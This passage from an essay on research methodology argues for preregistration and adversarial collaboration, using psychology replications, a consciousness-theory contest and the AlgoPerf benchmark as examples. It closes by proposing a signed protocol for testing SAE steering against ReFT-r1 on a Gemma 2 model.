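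Proponents who do take part may overfit to the test. If the company can resubmit its probe after seeing each score, it will gradually fit the probe to the 100 hidden requests, even without seeing them. The testers therefore have to limit the number of submissions or keep a second set of requests for the end. Amazon's organisers had a similar problem with their tests of usefulness. They kept adding new tests to stop defenders from overfitting, but found it hard to keep up with the attackers' changing strategies.

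Finally, a proponent can approve a study and then disown it. A large 2021 test of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily reduces it, included supporters of the theory. The estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. According to a critic on Replication Index, a later article about such projects focused on coordination errors and differences between the laboratories instead of accepting that the effect might be tiny. Such errors can shrink a real effect, but the critic replies that if they wiped it out at nearly every site, the effect must be extremely fragile. The supporters' approval would have meant more if they had also agreed in advance which errors would invalidate the test.

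## Protocols agreed before the results are known

A proponent who approves a test can still disown it later, so the two sides also need to write down, before anyone sees a result, how they will run the test and what they will conclude from it. Researchers have three established ways of doing this.

In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypothesis, method and analysis before they collect data, so readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers did. In a *registered report*, expert reviewers assess the plan before the data exist, and once they are satisfied, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design the test together and state in advance what each outcome would mean. McGill Health e-News' *landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness* links this approach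 to the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

If the outside team preregisters its test of the fraud probe without consulting the company, the team can no longer pick whichever threshold makes the probe look worst, but the company can still object afterwards to the use of layer 5. If the company reviews the plan for a registered report, it can object while the team still has time to change the layer. In an adversarial collaboration, the company has to sign the plan, so it must either persuade the team to use layer 20 or give up its complaint about layer 5.

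### What an early objection costs

After a failure, the company loses nothing by blaming layer 5. If it would do so after 90% of its failures, whether or not the layer was at fault, the bank learns nothing about the layer from the complaint.

Before the test, the same complaint is risky. If the company calls layer 5 unsuitable and the probe then catches 90 requests there, the company can hardly advertise the result. If the team moves to layer 20 and the probe still fails, the company has used up its best excuse. So a company that expected layer 5 to work would usually keep quiet. Suppose it would object in advance 80% of the time if layer 5 were wrong, but only 10% of the time if layer 5 were fine. A bank that gave layer 5 a 0.3 chance of being wrong should raise that, on hearing the early objection, to

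$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

A company that expects to lose could still list twenty objections in advance, hoping one will fit the result. The team can discourage this by asking the company to propose a change that would resolve each objection.

### Psychology's test of the objection

Psychologists have tested whether objections made in advance explain failed replications. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, published in 2015, tried to replicate 97 positive findings and succeeded with 36. Its teams had asked the original authors to comment on the replication plans, and 11 of the final plans left some of the authors' concerns unaddressed. Only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Gilbert, King, Pettigrew and Wilson argued in a 2016 critique that the unresolved faults probably explained the failures.

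Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, returned to 10 of the 11 studies. They revised each plan to address the original authors' concerns and submitted it to a journal, whose editor sought reviews from those authors or, failing that, from other experts. Some changes were small, such as using frogs instead of caterpillars as the control images in a study of young children. Others replaced online workers with undergraduates at elite universities, or Italian participants with Americans.

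The researchers then ran both the old plan and the revised one, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites. The table gives effects as correlations ($r$), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Version | Median sample | Median effect ($r$) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 76 | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| First replication | 85.5 | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| Old plan, run again | 562.5 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
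| Plan revised by experts | 629.5 | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in an outcome, and a correlation of 0.05 accounts for 0.25%. On average, the experts' revisions raised the correlation by 0.002 in one analysis (95% interval −0.04 to 0.04) and by 0.014 in another (−0.02 to 0.05).

Two revised studies succeeded and none of the old ones did, which a defender of the original findings could cite. But those two effects were 76% and 67% smaller than the originals, and the revised plan did clearly better than the old one in only one of the two. In a third study, on attitudes to race, the revised plan did clearly worse than the old one and produced an effect in the wrong direction. With ten studies, a difference or two in each direction could easily be luck.

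Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is useless. Competent researchers had already written the old plans using the original materials, so the comparison shows only what further expert review added. Some of the original findings may also have been false, and no revision could have made those replicate. Many Labs 4 had the same problem. Ten studies, chosen because of complaints about them, also can't represent all failed replications. Still, the results count heavily against Gilbert and colleagues' explanation of these ten failures, because the replicators made the changes the experts wanted and the effects stayed tiny.

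Some corrections in alignment research have worked, such as choosing SAE features by their output score, so it would be a mistake to apply these figures to the field. The design of Many Labs 5 is easier to adopt. Running the old plan again alongside the revised one separates the effect of the revision from the effects of a larger sample, new testers and a new setting. Arad and colleagues' re-run of unfiltered SAE steering provided the same control.

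### The pen and the camera

In the 1980s, Fritz Strack and two colleagues had people hold a pen in their mouths while they rated cartoons. Holding it between the teeth produces something like a smile, and holding it between the lips prevents one. The people who held it between their teeth found the cartoons funnier. This supported the *facial feedback hypothesis*, that facial expressions affect how people feel. Strack (2017) explains in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science. A Personal Perspective* that the pen was meant to keep people from realising that they were smiling, so that they couldn't infer from the smile that they were amused.

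In 2016 a replication at 17 laboratories did not find the original effect. According to *Kinds of Replication*, the average rating differed by only 0.03 between the two groups, with 1,894 participants in all. Phaf and Rotteveel (2023), in *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback*, list four departures from the original study. The replicators chose new cartoons, minimized contact between experimenters and participants, filmed the participants, and asked only about the emotional side of amusement.

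Strack blamed the camera, arguing that people who know they are being filmed become self-conscious and respond less to their own expressions. He raised this objection after the result, but he named one fault and made a prediction that others could check. Noah and colleagues ran the pen task with and without a camera. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports that the effect was significant only without the camera.

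Strack's explanation requires the two groups to differ from each other, and one significant result next to one non-significant result doesn't establish a difference. A meta-analysis of 138 facial feedback studies also gives the objection little support. Phaf and Rotteveel report that the average effect was 0.17 standard deviations when participants knew about a camera and 0.24 when they didn't know about one or none was present, and the intervals overlap widely.

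Phaf and Rotteveel suspect another of the four departures, the experimenter's absence, because they think a smile affects mood mainly when somebody else is there. When they re-sorted earlier studies by whether other people were present, the effects were larger in company. In company, effects were also stronger when participants knew about a camera, contrary to Strack's explanation. They rightly call the analysis exploratory, since they devised the grouping after the results were known. When a failed replication differs from the original in four ways, it is easy to find a plausible explanation afterwards for why any one of them caused the failure.

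The two sides then worked together on Many Smiles, which Coles, March and colleagues (2022) describe in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* as a global adversarial collaboration. It was also a registered report, with Strack as a co-author. They tested 3,878 people in 19 countries with three tasks. People felt happier when they copied a smiling face or deliberately moved the muscles used in smiling. Coles and colleagues found the evidence from the pen task "less conclusive". Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022) mentions one possible reason, that gripping a pen may involve clenching the teeth, which a real smile doesn't.

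The objectors were right that the 2016 failure didn't refute facial feedback in general, but they had a weaker case for the pen experiment itself. The pen was supposed to keep people from realising that they were smiling, and people who deliberately pose a smile may well realise it. The successful tasks therefore support the broad hypothesis but leave Strack's more specific claim in doubt. Similarly, if a proponent of steering defended "steering works" by switching to another kind of steering vector, a success would support the general claim but leave the claim about the original kind in doubt.

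### Two theories of consciousness and no verdict

An adversarial collaboration can follow its plan fairly closely and still leave both sides unconvinced. The Cogitate project tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and it arises mainly at the back of the brain.

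*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published. Participants would look at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Leading proponents of both theories agreed on what would count as a pass or a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

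*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people, recorded with two kinds of brain scan and, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. Both theories passed some tests and failed others. The expected second burst of prefrontal activity didn't occur, and areas at the back of the brain synchronized only briefly. The researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

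Each side then explained its failure. The proponents of integrated information theory blamed the recordings, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the analysts had relaxed the agreed rule for including electrodes. This implementation objection had a basis, because the analysts did depart from the plan. Ferrante and colleagues reply that keeping only the activated electrodes gave similar results. That partly answers the complaint about the rule, but it can't make up for the shortage of electrodes.

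Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of workspace theory, questioned the experiment's assumption that participants consciously saw each picture the whole time it was shown. They may have stopped thinking about a picture before it vanished, so its disappearance might not have changed what they were conscious of.

The plan fixed the predictions but couldn't fix every assumption behind them. It also tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise the location and keep the core, which is an example of what Lakatos called a hard core. The two sides also had no agreed formula for combining passes and failures into an overall judgement, which the researchers say the field urgently needs.

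The disagreement did narrow. Dehaene proposed making a picture's disappearance more interesting, for instance by having an object slip behind a screen. The missing burst that workspace theory predicts should then appear. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from more of the relevant brain areas. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, are among its authors.

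Preregistration also helped readers interpret one favourable result. The planned measure of whether brain areas were in step supported neither theory. The researchers then tried a second measure, and its results fitted workspace theory. Because the plan was public, readers can tell that the second measure was a second attempt and should treat its result as a lead to follow up.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the project revealed more about the weakness of the measurements than about the theories, which is a useful result but was expensive to get. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) sets a similarly modest standard for disputes between a theory's defender and an objector, at least when they argue without collecting data. Their collaboration succeeds if it produces a revised theory or new arguments that go well beyond the existing literature. A bank choosing between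 a probe and a filter needs more than new arguments or a revised theory, so tests of alignment techniques should also have a rule for deciding which side wins.

### A contest with fixed tuning rules

AlgoPerf, a contest that compares machine learning training algorithms such as optimizers, has such a rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the contest with the aim of ending a "cycle of hype and abandonment" for new algorithms. The paper acknowledges that entrants may have to think harder about tuning than inventors usually do.

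In the main division, entrants submit an algorithm together with a range of settings for the organisers to search, which must be the same for every task. The organisers draw five settings from that range, measure how long each takes to train a network to a target, and keep the fastest. They repeat this five times and score the median. In the other division, algorithms have to tune themselves within the timed run, but the time limit is three times as long. To discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the eight known tasks, the organisers also run altered versions of most of them. An algorithm that is too slow on an altered version loses its score on the original. In the first contest, four entries and the organisers' own baseline lost their scores on one task under this rule.

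*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 18 entries from 10 teams. The winner of the main division, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline, and four other entries beat the baseline. In the self-tuning division, only Schedule Free AdamW beat it, by about 8%. These speeds are approximate because the calculation counts a missed target as reached just after the deadline. Another self-tuning entry, AdamG, failed on every task, and its entrants couldn't blame the organisers' choice of settings because the algorithm set its own.

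An entrant in the main division could still complain that five settings are too few. But all entrants knew the limit before entering, so the complaint would be about the rules and not about how the organisers applied them.

A threshold fixed in advance can turn out to be too strict. On one standard image task, only one entry in the main division reached the target reliably. The baseline didn't, and several entries fell just short. The organisers had set this target by the same procedure as the others, but Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the search behind it happened to suit that task unusually well. A pilot run with the baseline could have exposed the problem, and the two sides could then have moved the threshold before either knew whom the change would help.

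Contests like this take a lot of computing time. Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or more than five and a half years on a single machine.

### Preregistration in AI research

Preregistered tests of steering, probing or unlearning seem to be rare, as do adversarial collaborations between an alignment technique's proponents and its critics. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests safety interventions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, and three of its four studies were preregistered. But the interventions were changes to prompts, so there was no choice of layer or feature to dispute.

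Other recent studies of language models use "preregistered" for commitments of differing strength. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for dated files in the project's own records, and acknowledges that no outside registry holds them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) lodged its plan with an outside registry, at first under embargo. The plan fixed the prompts, the scoring and the graphics card. It allowed one change of card before a certain point and required the researchers to stop if they needed another later.

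Researchers can also depart from a plan honestly. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures what language models leave out of medical answers, has a table listing the planned analyses next to those the researchers ran. The plan excluded empty answers, but the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. The table shows that under the original rule, five of the six models met the criterion for the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 didn't, so readers can judge how much the change matters.

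A dated plan proves less in AI research than in psychology. A psychologist can't secretly test 2,000 people over a weekend, but someone with a language model can run the whole experiment, look at the scores and then register a plan that fits them. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) made registering a plan after the fact much harder by sealing the thresholds, and the sentence to be published under each verdict, before anyone had generated the random numbers that assigned samples to conditions. The published verdict was "not supported". Testers of an alignment technique can get similar protection if someone else chooses the test cases after both sides have handed in their code.

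### A one-page protocol for SAE steering

The dispute over AxBench left open whether SAE steering with well-chosen features beats ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own steering method, at layer 31 of the larger Gemma 2 model. The protocol below would test both methods on the same concepts with the same judge. The two sides could negotiate the suggested numbers.

| Item | What both sides sign |
|---|---|
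| Claim | At layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, SAE steering puts a concept named by a user into answers better than ReFT-r1 does. |
| Who picks the features | The proponents of SAEs, by any procedure they like. They hand in code that picks a feature for each concept without human help. |
| Labels allowed | For each concept, 50 texts that contain it and 50 that don't. Every method gets the same texts. |
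| Tuning budget | 20 settings per concept for each method, scored on 10 practice instructions. |
| Baselines | ReFT-r1, set up by its inventors; a written prompt; and SAE steering with the old choice of feature, the one that best detects the concept. |
| Held-out concepts | 200 topics that a neutral person draws at random from an encyclopedia's index after all the code is in. Nobody may drop a topic. If the code finds no feature, SAE steering scores 0 on it. |
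| Measure | AxBench's three ratings on 10 new instructions per concept, combined for each answer before averaging. People who don't know which method wrote which answer check a random 300. |
| Positive control | Ten features that both sides agree steer well must average at least 0.8. If they don't, the sides repair the set-up before anyone draws the topics. |
| Threshold | SAE steering wins if it leads ReFT-r1 by at least 0.1 and the 95% interval is above 0. It loses if the whole interval is below 0.1. Any other result is undecided. |
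| If SAE steering wins | The critics say publicly that it beats ReFT-r1 at this task. If it also leads the old choice of feature by 0.1, they accept that the old choice made SAEs look worse than they are. |
| If SAE steering loses | The proponents withdraw the claim for this model and don't blame the features, labels or settings. |
| Either way | If the prompt leads SAE steering by 0.1, neither side recommends SAE steering where a prompt will do. |

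The rule against dropping topics matters most. The proponents can use Arad and colleagues' filter to choose among features, but not to choose among topics, which the AxBench re-run did. The test also includes the old choice of feature, for the same reason that Many Labs 5 reran the old plans.

Both sides should check before signing that the test is large enough. Suppose the lead of one method over the other varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 topics, the 95% interval extends on each side of the average lead by

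$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.07$$

A measured lead of 0.12 would then be a win for SAE steering, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.19. A lead of 0.01 would be a loss, since the interval would stop at 0.08. A lead of 0.06 would be undecided. If the true lead is 0.2, SAE steering will almost certainly win, but if it is exactly 0.1, the chance of a win is about one half. Proponents who expect a small advantage should therefore ask for more topics before they sign, since with 600 the interval would extend only 0.04 each way.

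The test would need about 168,000 short answers, nearly all of them for tuning. A judge would have a lot of text to read, but the job is probably small compared with AlgoPerf. It may be harder to persuade the inventors of two rival methods to sign the same protocol than to run the test.

Someone will still raise an objection that nobody foresaw, as Dehaene did, and a good protocol provides for this. The objector could name the fault, submit corrected code and predict the new lead, and the neutral person would then draw another 200 topics. For example, if the proponents say that layer 31 was the wrong choice and predict a lead of 0.15 at layer 20, they can have a rerun, and both sides already know how they will interpret the result.
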